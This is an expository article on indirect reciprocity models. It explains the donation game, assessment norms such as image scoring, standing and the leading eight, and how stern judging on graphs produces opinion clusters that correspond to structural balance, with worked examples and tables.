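# Indirect reciprocity on graphs: how private opinions about donors form, divide a population and become shared

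## Helping strangers for the sake of reputation

Indirect reciprocity can sustain cooperation among people who rarely meet the same partner twice. One person helps another and is later helped by a third person, who saw the help or heard about it. In direct reciprocity, the person who received the help returns it. The biologist Richard Alexander, who coined the term "indirect reciprocity", argued that human moral systems are examples of it. An everyday example is the auction site eBay, where customers rate their trading partners. Sigmund (2015), in *Moral assessment and moral hazard in indirect reciprocity*, credits the high level of honesty there to this very simple record of past conduct.

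Evolutionary game theorists study the mechanism with small models in which people hold opinions about one another, help or refuse according to those opinions, and revise them after watching others act. The models differ in whether everyone shares the same opinions. This matters because when each bystander judges alone and sometimes makes a mistake, people who follow the same rule can come to disagree about who is good.

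### The donation game

Nearly all of these models use the donation game, in which two people are picked at random. One of them, the donor, can pay a cost c to give the other, the recipient, a benefit b, where b > c > 0. If the donor refuses, neither gains or loses anything. An observer is anyone who sees the act and judges the donor. The literature often calls helping "cooperating" and refusing "defecting".

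Suppose that helping lowers the donor's payoff by 1 and raises the recipient's by 5. In a single encounter, the donor does better by refusing. Now let two people each decide once whether to help the other. If both help, each gains 4. If both refuse, each gets 0. If only one helps, the helper loses 1 and the other gains 5. Each person does better by 1 by refusing, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both refuse than if both help. In general, if helping lowers the donor's payoff by c and raises the recipient's by b, the four payoffs are b − c, 0, −c and b, which makes the game a special case of the prisoner's dilemma.

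When the game continues with other partners, helping can improve a player's reputation and so bring later benefits. Helping at a cost of 1 is worthwhile if it raises the expected number of those benefits by more than c/b, here 0.2. Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, derived a condition of the same form. Their simplest model contains defectors, who never help, and discriminators, who refuse to help anyone they know refused last time. A discriminator knows a recipient's last act with probability q and otherwise helps. Discriminators can resist invasion by a few defectors only if q is greater than c/b and people play, on average, more than (bq + c)/(bq − c) rounds. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 5, that means more than 1.5 rounds when everyone's last act is known, 2.3 when half are, and 9 when a quarter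 are.

### Rules for acting and rules for judging

A norm has two parts. The action rule determines whether a donor helps, based on the donor's own opinion of the recipient and, in some norms, of himself or herself. The assessment rule determines whether an observer regards the donor as good or bad afterward. Usage varies. For example, *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct* (2026) uses "social norm" to mean only the assessment rule.

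Assessment rules also differ in how much information they need. A first-order rule depends only on the donor's act. A second-order rule also depends on the recipient's standing, and a third-order rule adds the donor's standing before the act. The eBay ratings are first-order because they don't depend on the reputation of the customer who gives them.

In the models, an action error occurs when a donor means to help but fails to. An assessment error occurs, with probability ε, when an observer records the opposite of what the assessment rule prescribes. At ε = 0.02, an observer whose rule prescribes "good" records "bad" 2 times in 100. Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, instead model observers who misperceive the act, taking help for refusal or refusal for help. Mistaking one act for the other does no harm when the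 rule approves of both helping and refusing a bad recipient, whereas an assessment error still produces the wrong verdict.

### Why the act alone is a poor guide

The simplest assessment rule is image scoring, under which whoever helps is good and whoever refuses is bad. In Nowak and Sigmund's original version, a person's score is a whole number that rises by one with each act of help and falls by one with each refusal, and people help recipients whose score is at or above their own threshold. They simulated 100 people with a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.1, drew 125 pairs in each generation, and let people leave offspring in proportion to their payoff. After 150 generations almost everyone had the threshold 0, the most selective one that still lets newcomers receive help. When the simulation allowed occasional mutations, the population cycled instead. Unconditional helpers spread by chance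 among these discriminators, defectors then exploited the unconditional helpers, and discriminators drove out the defectors before the cycle repeated.

Part of the trouble is that image scoring gives people a bad reputation even when they refuse to help for good reason. Suppose Ben has refused somebody and counts as bad. Ada follows the discriminator strategy and refuses Ben, so she becomes bad too. Cleo, who meets Ada next, refuses her and becomes bad in turn. Sigmund calls this strategy paradoxical because the refusals that keep defectors in check also damage the reputations of the people who refuse.

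Suppose everyone shares the same opinions and helps exactly those who count as good, but intended help fails with probability e. Under image scoring, donors count as good only if they help, which requires a good recipient and no failure. If a share h of the population counts as good, that share therefore becomes (1 − e)h once everyone has had a turn as donor. With e = 0.05, a population that starts out wholly good has fewer than half its members in good standing after 14 turns each, and the share keeps falling towards zero.

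The economist Robert Sugden had already proposed a remedy in 1986, called standing, in which a refusal counts against the donor only when the recipient was good. Donors who refuse a bad recipient then stay good or become good, and the new share is (1 − e)h + (1 − h), or 1 − eh. It settles at 1/(1 + e), about 95 per cent for e = 0.05. *A tale of two defectors* (2003) similarly finds that when strategies compete and errors occur, image scoring cannot support indirect reciprocity, while standing is evolutionarily stable, meaning that a few newcomers who behave differently do worse than the people already there.

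Rules that approve of helping good recipients and condemn refusing to help them can differ only in how they judge helping bad recipients and refusing to help them. This leaves four possible rules, which *Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback* (2026) labels by these two judgements. Each entry below is the observer's new opinion of the donor.

| Assessment rule | Helps a good recipient | Refuses a good recipient | Helps a bad recipient | Refuses a bad recipient |
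|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | good | bad | good | bad |
| Simple standing (L3) | good | bad | good | good |
| Stern judging (L6) | good | bad | bad | good |
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad |

The usual action rule for all four is to help good recipients and refuse bad ones. Shunning fails the calculation above because, like image scoring, it judges a donor bad for refusing a bad recipient. Stern judging does as well as simple standing in that calculation, because the two rules differ only in how they judge a donor who helps a bad recipient, and nobody does that as long as everyone agrees on who is bad. Murase and Hilbe (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization*, list simple standing and stern judging as the only ones of the four that promote evolutionarily stable cooperation when opinions are shared.

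### The leading eight

Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched all norms up to the third order for those that sustain cooperation. A third-order assessment rule judges the donor as good or bad in each of eight situations, because the donor's standing, the act and the recipient's standing can each take two values. This gives 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. An action rule tells the donor whether to help for each of the four combinations of the two players' standings, which gives 16 rules. In *How should we define goodness?*, Ohtsuki and Iwasa (2004) tested all 256 × 16 = 4096 combinations and found eight, now called the leading eight, that maintain a high level of cooperation and are evolutionarily stable, even with errors in carrying out help and in reporting what happened. In *The leading eight*, Ohtsuki and Iwasa (2006) explained the success of these norms by the features they share.

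In the next table, "G helps B" means that a good donor helps a bad recipient, and the other headings follow the same pattern. Each entry is the verdict on the donor, good (G) or bad (B), except in the last column, which gives the action rule for a bad donor who meets a bad recipient. In every other situation, the eight action rules agree that donors help good recipients and that good donors refuse to help bad ones.

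| Norm | G helps G | G refuses G | G helps B | G refuses B | B helps G | B refuses G | B helps B | B refuses B | Bad donor, bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 (standing) | G | B | G | G | G | B | G | B | help |
| L2 (consistent standing) | G | B | B | G | G | B | G | B | help |
| L3 (simple standing) | G | B | G | G | G | B | G | G | refuse |
| L4 | G | B | G | G | G | B | B | G | refuse |
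| L5 | G | B | B | G | G | B | G | G | refuse |
| L6 (stern judging) | G | B | B | G | G | B | B | G | refuse |
| L7 (staying) | G | B | G | G | G | B | B | B | refuse |
| L8 (judging) | G | B | B | G | G | B | B | B | refuse |

Five of the eight verdicts are the same in every row. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, describe what these five verdicts do. Good people who help each other stay good. Anyone who refuses to help a good person gets a bad reputation, which identifies defectors. A good donor may refuse a bad recipient without penalty, and a bad donor can regain a good reputation by helping someone good. Glynatsi and colleagues add that human behaviour seems largely consistent with these principles, but that the evidence is mixed on whether real people accept a justified refusal as justified.

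The norms differ over the remaining three verdicts, each of which can be good or bad, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 norms. They form four pairs (L1 and L2, L3 and L5, L4 and L6, L7 and L8), and the two norms in each pair disagree only about a good donor who helps a bad recipient. L7 is named for leaving a donor's standing unchanged after any dealings with a bad person. L1 and L2 have a different action rule because they are the only norms under which a bad donor becomes good by helping a bad recipient and stays bad by refusing. Under the other six, a bad donor who refuses to help a bad recipient is judged at least as well as one who helps, and avoids the cost of helping.

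The leading eight are stable only in the sense that, as Sigmund points out, no minority can do better by acting differently while everyone is still judged by the same assessment rule. Whether people who judge differently could spread is a separate question.

### Shared opinions and private ones

Ohtsuki and Iwasa assumed public assessment, in which the whole population shares one opinion of each person, as if everyone adopted the verdict of a single observer who watches each act. If that verdict is mistaken, everyone holds the same mistaken opinion, and the next donor and the next observer still rely on the same opinion. Under private assessment, each observer judges separately, makes separate errors, and may miss some acts.

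An image matrix records private opinions in a table with a row for each judge and a column for each person judged. Under public assessment all entries in a column are equal, so a population of 100 has only 100 opinions to track, compared with 10,000 under private assessment, including each person's opinion of themselves. Private assessment dates from the start of the field, when Nowak and Sigmund ran a version of their model in which about ten randomly chosen onlookers saw each act and everyone kept private scores. Cooperative strategies made up on average 90 per cent of the population in groups of 20, 47 per cent in groups of 50 and 18 per cent in groups of 100, because a smaller fraction of a larger group learns of any one act.

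Whether assessment is public or private can determine whether a norm succeeds or fails. Murase and Hilbe observe that stern judging is often the most favourable norm in models with public assessment but highly inefficient in most models with private assessment. Hilbe and colleagues found that most of the leading eight are no longer stable when information is private and noisy. Network versions of the model restrict information further, since only people linked to both the donor and the recipient see the act.

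Three people are enough to show how a disagreement spreads. Ada, Ben and Cleo all follow stern judging, and each regards all three as good, except that Cleo regards Ben as bad because of an assessment error. Ada is now the donor and Ben the recipient. Ada helps Ben because she regards him as good, and all three see this without error. The table gives their opinions and the one change that results.

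| Judge | Opinion of Ada | Opinion of Ben | Opinion of Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | good | good | good |
| Ben | good | good | good |
| Cleo | good, then bad | bad | good |

Ada and Ben think Ada helped a good person, which is good. Cleo thinks Ada helped a bad person, which is bad under stern judging. Cleo applied the rule correctly, but the single error has led to two disagreements. If the three had followed L1, L3, L4 or L7, Cleo would still have thought well of Ada, because under these norms a good donor who helps a bad recipient stays good. Under L2, L5 or L8, Cleo would have judged Ada bad, as under stern judging.

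The milder norms offer no such protection if Cleo is the donor instead. Cleo refuses Ben, whom she considers bad, and still considers herself good, because under all eight norms a good donor who refuses a bad recipient stays good. Ada and Ben see her refuse someone they consider good, so under all eight norms they regard her as bad. Under image scoring, all three would agree that Cleo is bad, because that rule ignores the recipient.

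## One round on a graph: who acts, who sees and how opinions change

In the example of Ada, Ben and Cleo, all three knew each other and saw everything. In a larger population some people have never met, so a model must specify who deals with whom and who sees the outcome. Many models do this with a graph, which consists of people and the links between them. A link means that two people know each other and each holds an opinion of the other. The two opinions can differ, so Ada may think well of Ben while he thinks badly of her.

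### The steps of a round

In *Exact Cluster Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity in Complete Graphs*, Bae, Shimada and Baek (2024) link each pair of N people with probability p. The links stay fixed while opinions change, and everyone follows the same norm. Each round has three steps.

1. A random draw picks a donor d from the whole population. A second draw picks a recipient r from the donor's neighbours, the people to whom the donor has a link.
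2. The donor helps or refuses, depending on the donor's own opinions and the action rule. Donors always carry out what they intend, so there are no action errors.
3. The donor, the recipient and everyone with links to both of them observe the act. Each observer o replaces the old opinion of the donor, σ(o,d), with the new opinion σ'(o,d) that the assessment rule prescribes. With a small probability ε, an observer records the opposite.

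The second draw may also pick the donor as the recipient. Allowing this simplifies the mathematics. In a complete graph it happens on average once in N rounds. In *Indirect reciprocity as a dynamics for weak balance*, Bae, Shimada and Baek (2025) treat it as negligible when N is large.

Only opinions of the donor change in a round. A round therefore rewrites at most one column of the image matrix.

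With fewer links, fewer people see each act. A third person has links to both donor and recipient with probability p². In a population of 100 with p = 0.9, on average, about 79 of the 98 others see an act, and with p = 0.5 about 25 do.

### Stern judging as a product

With good written as +1 and bad as −1, the whole update under stern judging (L6) is a single multiplication:

σ'(o,d) = σ(o,r) · σ(d,r)

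The observer's new opinion of the donor equals the observer's opinion of the recipient times the donor's opinion of the recipient, where good is +1 and bad is −1. The donor's opinion can replace the act in this product because a donor who follows stern judging helps exactly those recipients he or she considers good. The observer therefore judges the donor good if the two agree about the recipient and bad if they disagree.

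| Observer's opinion of the recipient, σ(o,r) | Donor's opinion of the recipient, σ(d,r) | Act | Product | New opinion of the donor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | helps | +1 | good |
| +1 | −1 | refuses | −1 | bad |
| −1 | +1 | helps | −1 | bad |
| −1 | −1 | refuses | +1 | good |

The last column matches the row for stern judging in the earlier table of assessment rules. The product is +1 when its two factors are equal, so observers think well of a donor exactly when they agree with the donor about the recipient. The formula does not include the observer's earlier opinion of the donor, so a new act completely replaces that opinion, along with any mistake in it.

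*Group Formation through Indirect Reciprocity* (Oishi, Shimada and Ito, 2012) describes how the formula changes the image matrix on a complete graph. The donor's column becomes a copy of the recipient's column if the donor helps, or the recipient's column with every sign reversed if the donor refuses. Either way, people who disagreed about the recipient now disagree about the donor. Of the 16 possible rules that depend only on the act and the observer's opinion of the recipient, 12 can remove disagreement, because at least one act earns the same verdict from every observer. Under simple standing, for instance, everyone approves of a donor who helps. Stern judging is one of the other four.

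A model can't always use the donor's opinion of the recipient in place of the donor's act. Under L1 and L2, donors who think badly of themselves help recipients they regard as bad, so Bae, Shimada and Baek write the act as a separate quantity for those two norms. A model with action errors would also have to do this.

### The one verdict that separates L4 from stern judging

Le, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling sternness in judging a good person who helps the bad*, write L4 as stern judging with one exception:

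- σ'(o,d) = +1 if σ(o,d) = +1, σ(d,r) = +1 and σ(o,r) = −1;
- σ'(o,d) = σ(o,r) · σ(d,r) in all other cases.

The exception is a good donor who helps a bad recipient, the only case in which L4 and L6 differ. Under L4 the observer still sees this donor as good, but under L6 (stern judging) the observer comes to see the donor as bad, because (−1) · (+1) = −1.

The two cases also fit into one formula. The version in the 2024 paper by Bae, Shimada and Baek has eight terms, which can be rearranged as

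σ'(o,d) = σ(o,r) · σ(d,r) + ¼ [1 + σ(o,d)] · [1 + σ(d,r)] · [1 − σ(o,r)]

Each square bracket equals either 2 or 0. In the exceptional case all three equal 2, so the added term is 8/4 = 2 and raises the product from −1 to +1. In every other case at least one bracket is 0, so the added term is 0 and the product is unchanged. L4 is a third-order norm because the new opinion also depends on the observer's earlier opinion of the donor, σ(o,d).

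Judging (L8) is also stern judging with one exception, but its exception is harsher. A bad donor who refuses to help a bad recipient stays bad, although the product would be +1. Staying (L7) has both exceptions.

### Three rounds with one link missing

Suppose that Ada, Ben, Cleo and Dan follow stern judging, and that every pair except Ben and Dan know each other. There are then 14 opinions instead of 16, counting people's opinions of themselves. At the start, every opinion is good except Cleo's opinion of herself. In the tables below, an arrow marks an opinion that changed in that round.

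In round 1, Ben is the donor and Ada is the recipient. Ben regards Ada as good and helps her. Ada, Ben and Cleo observe this, but Dan does not because he has no link to Ben. All three observers regard Ada as good and should judge Ben good, but Cleo makes an assessment error and records "bad".

| After round 1 | Opinion of Ada | Opinion of Ben | Opinion of Cleo | Opinion of Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
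| Ada | good | good | good | good |
| Ben | good | good | good | no link |
| Cleo | good | good → bad | bad | good |
| Dan | good | no link | good | good |

In round 2, Cleo is the donor and Ben the recipient. She refuses because she now regards him as bad. Ada and Ben regard him as good, so when they see her refuse, they judge her bad. Cleo's new opinion of herself is (−1) · (−1) = +1, so she now regards herself as good. Dan knows Cleo but not Ben, so he sees nothing and still regards her as good.

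| After round 2 | Opinion of Ada | Opinion of Ben | Opinion of Cleo | Opinion of Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | good | good | good → bad | good |
| Ben | good | good | good → bad | no link |
| Cleo | good | bad | bad → good | good |
| Dan | good | no link | good | good |

In round 3, Dan is the donor and Cleo the recipient. Dan helps Cleo. Ada, Cleo and Dan observe, but Ben does not. Cleo and Dan both think Cleo is good, so they judge Dan good. Ada thinks Cleo is bad, so she judges Dan bad for helping.

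| After round 3 | Opinion of Ada | Opinion of Ben | Opinion of Cleo | Opinion of Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | good | good | bad | good → bad |
| Ben | good | good | bad | no link |
| Cleo | good | bad | good | good |
| Dan | good | no link | good | good |

Four of the 14 opinions are now bad. One is Cleo's error, and the other three follow from people applying the rule correctly. Ada's bad opinion of Dan also depends on the missing link between Dan and Ben. If Dan had known Ben and thought well of him, he would have seen Cleo's refusal in round 2, judged her bad and refused her in round 3, and Ada would have approved. L4 would also have prevented Ada's bad opinion of Dan.

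The missing link left no opinion out of date in rounds 1 and 3, because the person who saw nothing had no link to the donor and so had no opinion of the donor to revise. In round 2 Dan had an opinion of the donor, and it went out of date. *Balanced-imbalanced transitions in indirect reciprocity dynamics on networks* (Oishi, Miyano and colleagues, 2021) calls people in Dan's position non-observing neighbours. In a population of 100 with p = 0.5, an average act has about 25 of them, as many as it has third-party observers. The paper's explanation of why opinions on some networks do not settle relies mainly on these neighbours.

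### Opinions of oneself and of each other

Cleo formed a new opinion of herself in round 2 because donors observe their own acts. When the observer is the donor, the formula for stern judging becomes σ'(d,d) = σ(d,r) · σ(d,r), which is +1 whatever the donor thinks of the recipient. Without errors, people therefore think well of themselves from their first act as donor onwards, and the same is true under L1 to L5. In a population of 100, it takes about 520 rounds on average for everyone to have been a donor. Under L7 and L8, donors who think badly of themselves and refuse a recipient they consider bad keep their bad opinion of themselves until they help someone they consider good.

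Recipients use their opinions of themselves when they judge whoever has just helped or refused them. When the observer is the recipient, the formula becomes σ'(r,d) = σ(r,r) · σ(d,r). If the recipient's self-opinion is good, this reduces to σ(d,r), so the recipient's new opinion of the donor matches the donor's opinion of the recipient. Ben and Cleo thought badly of each other after round 2, and Cleo and Dan thought well of each other after round 3. If Cleo had still thought badly of herself in round 3, she would have judged Dan bad for helping her.

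If two linked people have no neighbour in common, this agreement is permanent in the absence of errors, because neither ever sees the other deal with anyone else. Common neighbours can undo it. Ada and Dan thought well of each other until she saw him help Cleo and came to think badly of him, while he still thought well of her. Oishi, Miyano and colleagues count the pairs affected in each round. The donor and the recipient end up with matching opinions of each other, while the donor and each common neighbour may start or stop matching. At p = 0.5 in a population of 100, one pair is certain to match and about 25 others may start or stop matching. In sparse networks, where most acts have no third-party observer, mutual opinions come to match quickly.

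### What a network can restrict

A network can limit who meets whom, who observes an act, and whose strategy people copy. Models differ in which of these limits they impose, so a result from one model may not hold in another.

In the model above, links limit who can meet and who can observe whom. Everyone keeps the same norm throughout, so nobody copies anyone else. These limits disappear on the complete graph, for which Bae, Shimada and Baek derive their exact results. Oishi, Miyano and colleagues study stern judging with missing links, using the same kind of update without errors.

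In *The Evolution of Reputation-Based Cooperation in Regular Networks* (Sasaki, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2017), people help and copy only their neighbours but form opinions of the whole population. The model has 400 people on a ring, each linked to the k nearest others. After each person has been the donor 50 times, everyone compares payoffs with a randomly chosen neighbour and may adopt that neighbour's strategy. Even with k = 2, people hold opinions of hundreds of others they will never be able to help. Donors do not judge themselves, and their opinions of themselves stay good by assumption.

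Podder, Righi and Takács (2021) do nearly the reverse in *Local reputation, local selection, and the leading eight norms*. Any two people can meet, but in the local version of the model only a person's neighbours know that person's reputation, and each neighbour witnesses a given interaction with probability δ. Before deciding whether to help, a player asks a random neighbour of the other player. Players cannot rely on their own knowledge of the other, so everyone needs at least two neighbours. Copying can also be local, where people may adopt the strategy of their most successful neighbour, or global, where they compare average payoffs across the population. Combining the two kinds of reputation with the two kinds of copying gives four variants.

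| Model | Who meets | Who observes | Whose strategy people copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bae and colleagues (2024), Oishi and colleagues (2021) | neighbours | donor, recipient and their common neighbours | nobody's |
| Sasaki and colleagues | neighbours | everyone, or one observer for all | a random neighbour's |
| Podder and colleagues, fully local variant | anyone | each player's neighbours, with probability δ | the most successful neighbour's |

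Models without a network also differ in who observes. Everyone observes every act in the 2012 model by Oishi, Shimada and Ito and in the one by Le and colleagues, as under the common-neighbour scheme on a complete graph. In a scheme described by Murase and Hilbe, each person sees a given act with probability q, so in a population of 100 with q = 0.1, about ten people revise their opinion of the donor at the same time.

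Models with a single observer differ in whose opinions the observation changes. In the solitary observation model, a randomly chosen person sees the act and revises only their own opinion, which changes at most one entry in the image matrix. In Sasaki and colleagues' public-assessment version, a representative observer judges the donor on everyone's behalf. The number of people who judge the same act, and whether they share the verdict, affects how far opinions agree across the population.

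Murase and Hilbe also discuss a gossip model that connects these two extremes. Each person first judges every other person on one randomly chosen act. Randomly chosen pairs then talk about randomly chosen people, and in each conversation one person adopts the other's opinion of the person they discuss. Without gossip, the model is equivalent to solitary observation, and it approaches public assessment as gossip continues.

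## When opinions stop changing: stationary states and social balance

Ada, Ben, Cleo and Dan changed at least one opinion in each of their three rounds. Without errors, a population can also reach a stationary configuration, a set of opinions that no further round can change, whoever the donor and recipient are. Donors then keep helping and refusing the same people, and each observer's new opinion matches the old one. On a complete graph, the stationary configurations of stern judging are exactly the balanced configurations of an older theory in social psychology.

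### Triangles of friends and enemies

The psychologist Fritz Heider proposed balance theory in 1946. *Structural balance in complex networks* (Vaccario, Górski and colleagues, 2026) summarises his hypothesis that a person tends to like somebody who shares their attitude towards a third person or thing, and to dislike somebody whose attitude differs. Dorwin Cartwright and Frank Harary later restated the idea in terms of graphs, in which any two people are either friends (+1) or enemies (−1). A triangle of three people is balanced if the product of its three signs is +1.

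| Relations among three people | Product | Balanced | Weakly balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three friendships | +1 | yes | yes |
| One friendship, two enmities | +1 | yes | yes |
| Two friendships, one enmity | −1 | no | no |
| Three enmities | −1 | no | yes |

Easley and Kleinberg (2010), in *Positive and Negative Relationships*, explain why the two kinds of unbalanced triangle might not last. A person whose two friends are enemies has a reason to reconcile them or to side with one of them. Among three enemies, any two have a reason to join forces against the third.

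In 1953 Harary proved the structure theorem, which states that a complete graph in which every triangle is balanced can take only two forms. Either everyone is friends with everyone (paradise), or there are two clusters, with friendships inside each and enmities between them. To prove this, we put Ada and her friends in one cluster and her enemies in the other. Two friends of Ada must be friends with each other, and a friend and an enemy of Ada must be enemies, because otherwise they and Ada would form a triangle with two friendships and one enmity. Two enemies of Ada must be friends, because otherwise all three would be enemies. The converse also holds, since any three people drawn from two such clusters form a balanced triangle.

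James Davis argued that three mutual enemies are often under little pressure to change. Weak balance therefore rules out only the triangle with two friendships and one enmity. The weak version of the structure theorem is that a weakly balanced complete graph consists of any number of mutually hostile clusters with only friendships inside each. The proof starts with any person, Ada. Her friends are friends with one another and enemies of everyone else, so they and Ada form one cluster. Her enemies may be friends or enemies of each other, so the proof repeats this step among them until nobody is left.

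Vaccario and colleagues stress that balance means consistency, not harmony. Easley and Kleinberg's example is Europe, where alliances shifted between 1872 and 1907 and ended in a balanced division, with Britain, France and Russia on one side and Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy on the other. Across the many fields that Vaccario and colleagues review, the evidence for balance is strongest in groups of three and weakest in whole networks.

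### Stern judging

Heider's relations are the same in both directions, while opinions in the model need not be. The proof for stern judging therefore has to show that opinions are mutual as well as balanced. The observer's new opinion of the donor is σ(o,r) · σ(d,r), so a configuration is stationary if this product always equals the old opinion:

σ(o,d) = σ(o,r) · σ(d,r) for every o, d and r.

Multiply both sides by σ(o,d). The left side becomes σ(o,d)², which is 1 because an opinion is either +1 or −1. The condition becomes

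σ(o,d) · σ(o,r) · σ(d,r) = 1,

which is the condition for a balanced triangle. Multiplying by σ(o,d) again restores the first equation, so the argument works in both directions. A configuration is stationary under stern judging exactly when this product is +1 for every choice of observer, donor and recipient.

In their 2021 paper, Oishi and colleagues separate the condition into three parts, according to who the observer is.

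- If the observer is the donor, the condition reduces to σ(d,d) = 1, so everyone thinks well of themselves.
- If the observer is the recipient, it reduces to σ(r,d) = σ(d,r), so any two people hold the same opinion of each other.
- If the observer is a third person, the product of the three opinions must be +1.

Since opinions are mutual, they amount to friendships and enmities in Heider's sense, and the structure theorem applies. On a complete graph, opinions under stern judging can therefore stop changing only in paradise, where everyone is friends, or when the population is divided into two hostile clusters.

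Each act under stern judging makes the product of the three opinions +1 for the donor, the recipient and each observer, but it can upset other relations. When Cleo turned against Ada for helping Ben, this product rose from −1 to +1, but Ada and Cleo no longer had matching opinions of each other.

Other models of balance can settle in unbalanced states. In one model by Tibor Antal and colleagues, two people change their relation only if this does not increase the number of unbalanced triangles. Suppose that nine people form three friendly clusters of three, all hostile to one another. If two people from different clusters became friends, they would balance the three triangles that they form with members of the third cluster but unbalance the four that they form with their own friends. The total would rise, so they stay hostile and the population does not change. Under stern judging, the same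 population would start to change at once. When a member of one cluster refuses to help a member of another, the members of the third cluster come to think well of the donor, because they also think badly of the recipient.

Missing links weaken the result, because the condition covers only people who all know one another. Suppose that Ada and Cleo each know Ben and Dan, but Ada does not know Cleo and Ben does not know Dan. The four links form a square without triangles, so each pair of neighbours can be friends or enemies independently of the others. This gives 2⁴ = 16 stationary configurations, but only eight of them divide people into at most two hostile clusters. If Ada and Ben are enemies and the other three pairs are friends, no such division exists, because a chain of friendships through Dan and Cleo links Ada to Ben. *Partitioning signed networks* (Traag, Doreian and Mrvar, 2018) therefore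 defines balance on incomplete graphs by cycles of any length, each of which must contain an even number of enmities. The rest of this section concerns complete graphs.

### All eight norms

We can apply the same test to the other seven norms by going through the eight possible combinations of three opinions. The last column lists the norms under which the observer's opinion of the donor does not change when the donor acts. The entries for L1 and L2 assume that donors already think well of themselves and so help exactly those they consider good.

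| Observer's opinion of the donor | Donor's opinion of the recipient | Observer's opinion of the recipient | Triangle | Opinion stays the same under |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | good | good | balanced | all eight |
| good | bad | bad | balanced | all eight |
| bad | bad | good | balanced | all eight |
| bad | good | bad | balanced | L4, L6, L7, L8 |
| bad | bad | bad | weakly balanced | L1, L2, L7, L8 |
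| good | good | bad | unbalanced | L1, L3, L4, L7 |
| good | bad | good | unbalanced | none |
| bad | good | good | unbalanced | none |

L6 (stern judging) appears in all four balanced rows and no others, as the proof requires. L4 appears in the same four rows and in one unbalanced row, where a good donor helps a bad recipient.

Bae and colleagues (2024) exclude this candidate by letting the same three people act in different roles. Suppose Cleo thinks well of Ada and badly of Ben, and Ada thinks well of Ben. When Ada helps Ben, Cleo's opinion of Ada does not change. If the configuration is stationary, Ben must also think well of Ada, because he thinks well of himself and sees her help him. Now let Ben be the donor and Ada the recipient. Ben helps Ada, so Cleo sees a person she considers bad help a person she considers good. Under L4, as under all the leading eight, this makes the donor good,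 so Cleo changes her mind about Ben and the configuration is not stationary.

Conversely, every balanced configuration is stationary under L4, because nobody in it ever sees a good donor help a bad recipient. L4 and stern judging therefore have the same stationary configurations on a complete graph.

Two judgments about a bad donor who meets a bad recipient determine the remaining norms: whether helping makes the donor good, and whether refusing does.

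| | Refusing a bad recipient makes a bad donor good | Refusing a bad recipient leaves a bad donor bad |
|---|---|---|
| **Helping a bad recipient leaves a bad donor bad** | L4, L6: stationary exactly when balanced | L7, L8: stationary exactly when weakly balanced |
| **Helping a bad recipient makes a bad donor good** | L3, L5: neither equivalence holds | L1, L2: neither equivalence holds |

#### Many clusters under staying and judging

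Under L7 (staying) and L8 (judging), three mutual enemies can remain enemies. When one of them refuses another, the third already thinks badly of both and goes on doing so. L8 appears in the four balanced rows and in the row with three bad opinions, and these five are exactly the weakly balanced combinations. In their 2025 paper, Bae and colleagues prove this equivalence with a formula that equals −1 when exactly one of the three opinions is bad and +1 otherwise:

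W(x,y,z) = ¼ (1 − xyz)(xy + yz + zx − 1) + ½ (1 + xyz)

If the product xyz is +1, the first term is 0 and W is 1. If xyz is −1, the second term is 0, and the first term is 1 when all three opinions are bad and −1 when only one is. The same equivalence is stated for L7, which has the same additional row as L4, and exchanging the roles excludes that row in the same way.

Bae and colleagues leave people's opinions of themselves out of this analysis. This makes little difference, because only people who think badly of everybody can keep a bad opinion of themselves forever, and they form clusters of their own.

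In *Instability of group formation through indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, Isagozawa, Shirakura and Tanabe (2016) simulated judging in a population of 100 where everyone saw every act and nobody made errors. They started from random opinions, each good with probability 0.7, and found many exclusive groups after 60,000 rounds. To make the groups visible, they sorted the image matrix as in the proof of the weak structure theorem, placing the first person's friends together and then repeating this for the remaining people.

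Their measure of exclusiveness is in effect the share of good opinions that the other person returns. It equals 1 in every weakly balanced configuration with at least one friendship, but it also equals 1 if Ada has two friends who are enemies of each other. The equivalence with weak balance rules out the second case once opinions under judging have stopped changing.

Isagozawa and colleagues also found that groups that had already formed did not change when only some people saw each act. This is because no observer would revise an opinion in a stationary configuration, so it does not matter who sees an act.

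#### How helping a friend wins over enemies

Under L1, L2, L3 and L5, a bad donor becomes good by helping a bad recipient, and a division into hostile clusters cannot last. Suppose Ben and Cleo are friends, Ada is the enemy of both, and all three think well of themselves. This triangle is balanced, but three rounds are enough to end the hostility.

1. Ben helps Cleo. Ada considers both of them bad, but she now judges Ben good for helping.
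2. Ada helps Ben. Ben and Cleo considered Ada bad, but she has helped somebody they consider good, so both now think well of her.
3. Cleo helps Ben. Ada now considers Ben good, so she judges Cleo good as well.

All three now think well of one another. Other draws can delay this. For example, if Ben is the donor and Ada the recipient in round 2, he refuses her and she thinks badly of him again. Under L4, L6, L7 and L8, Ada would still consider Ben bad after round 1.

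In larger populations, everyone on the hostile side changes their opinion of Ben in the same round, because they all thought both he and Cleo were bad.

Under L3 and L5, paradise is the only stationary configuration in a population of three or more. Suppose Ada always thought badly of Ben. Under these norms, a bad donor stays bad only by refusing a good recipient, so Ben would have to think badly of everybody else, and Ada would have to think well of everybody except him. But since Ben thinks badly of Ada, the same reasoning requires him to think well of everybody except her. He would then have to think both well and badly of a third person, Cleo, which is impossible.

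This agrees with the 2012 paper by Oishi and colleagues, who derived the stationary states of the 16 rules that ignore the donor's standing, for large populations that start from random opinions. When donors help those they consider good, simple standing (L3) leads to everyone helping everyone, shunning leads to nobody helping, and image scoring leads to one or the other. Stern judging is the only one of the 16 rules that produces exclusive groups.

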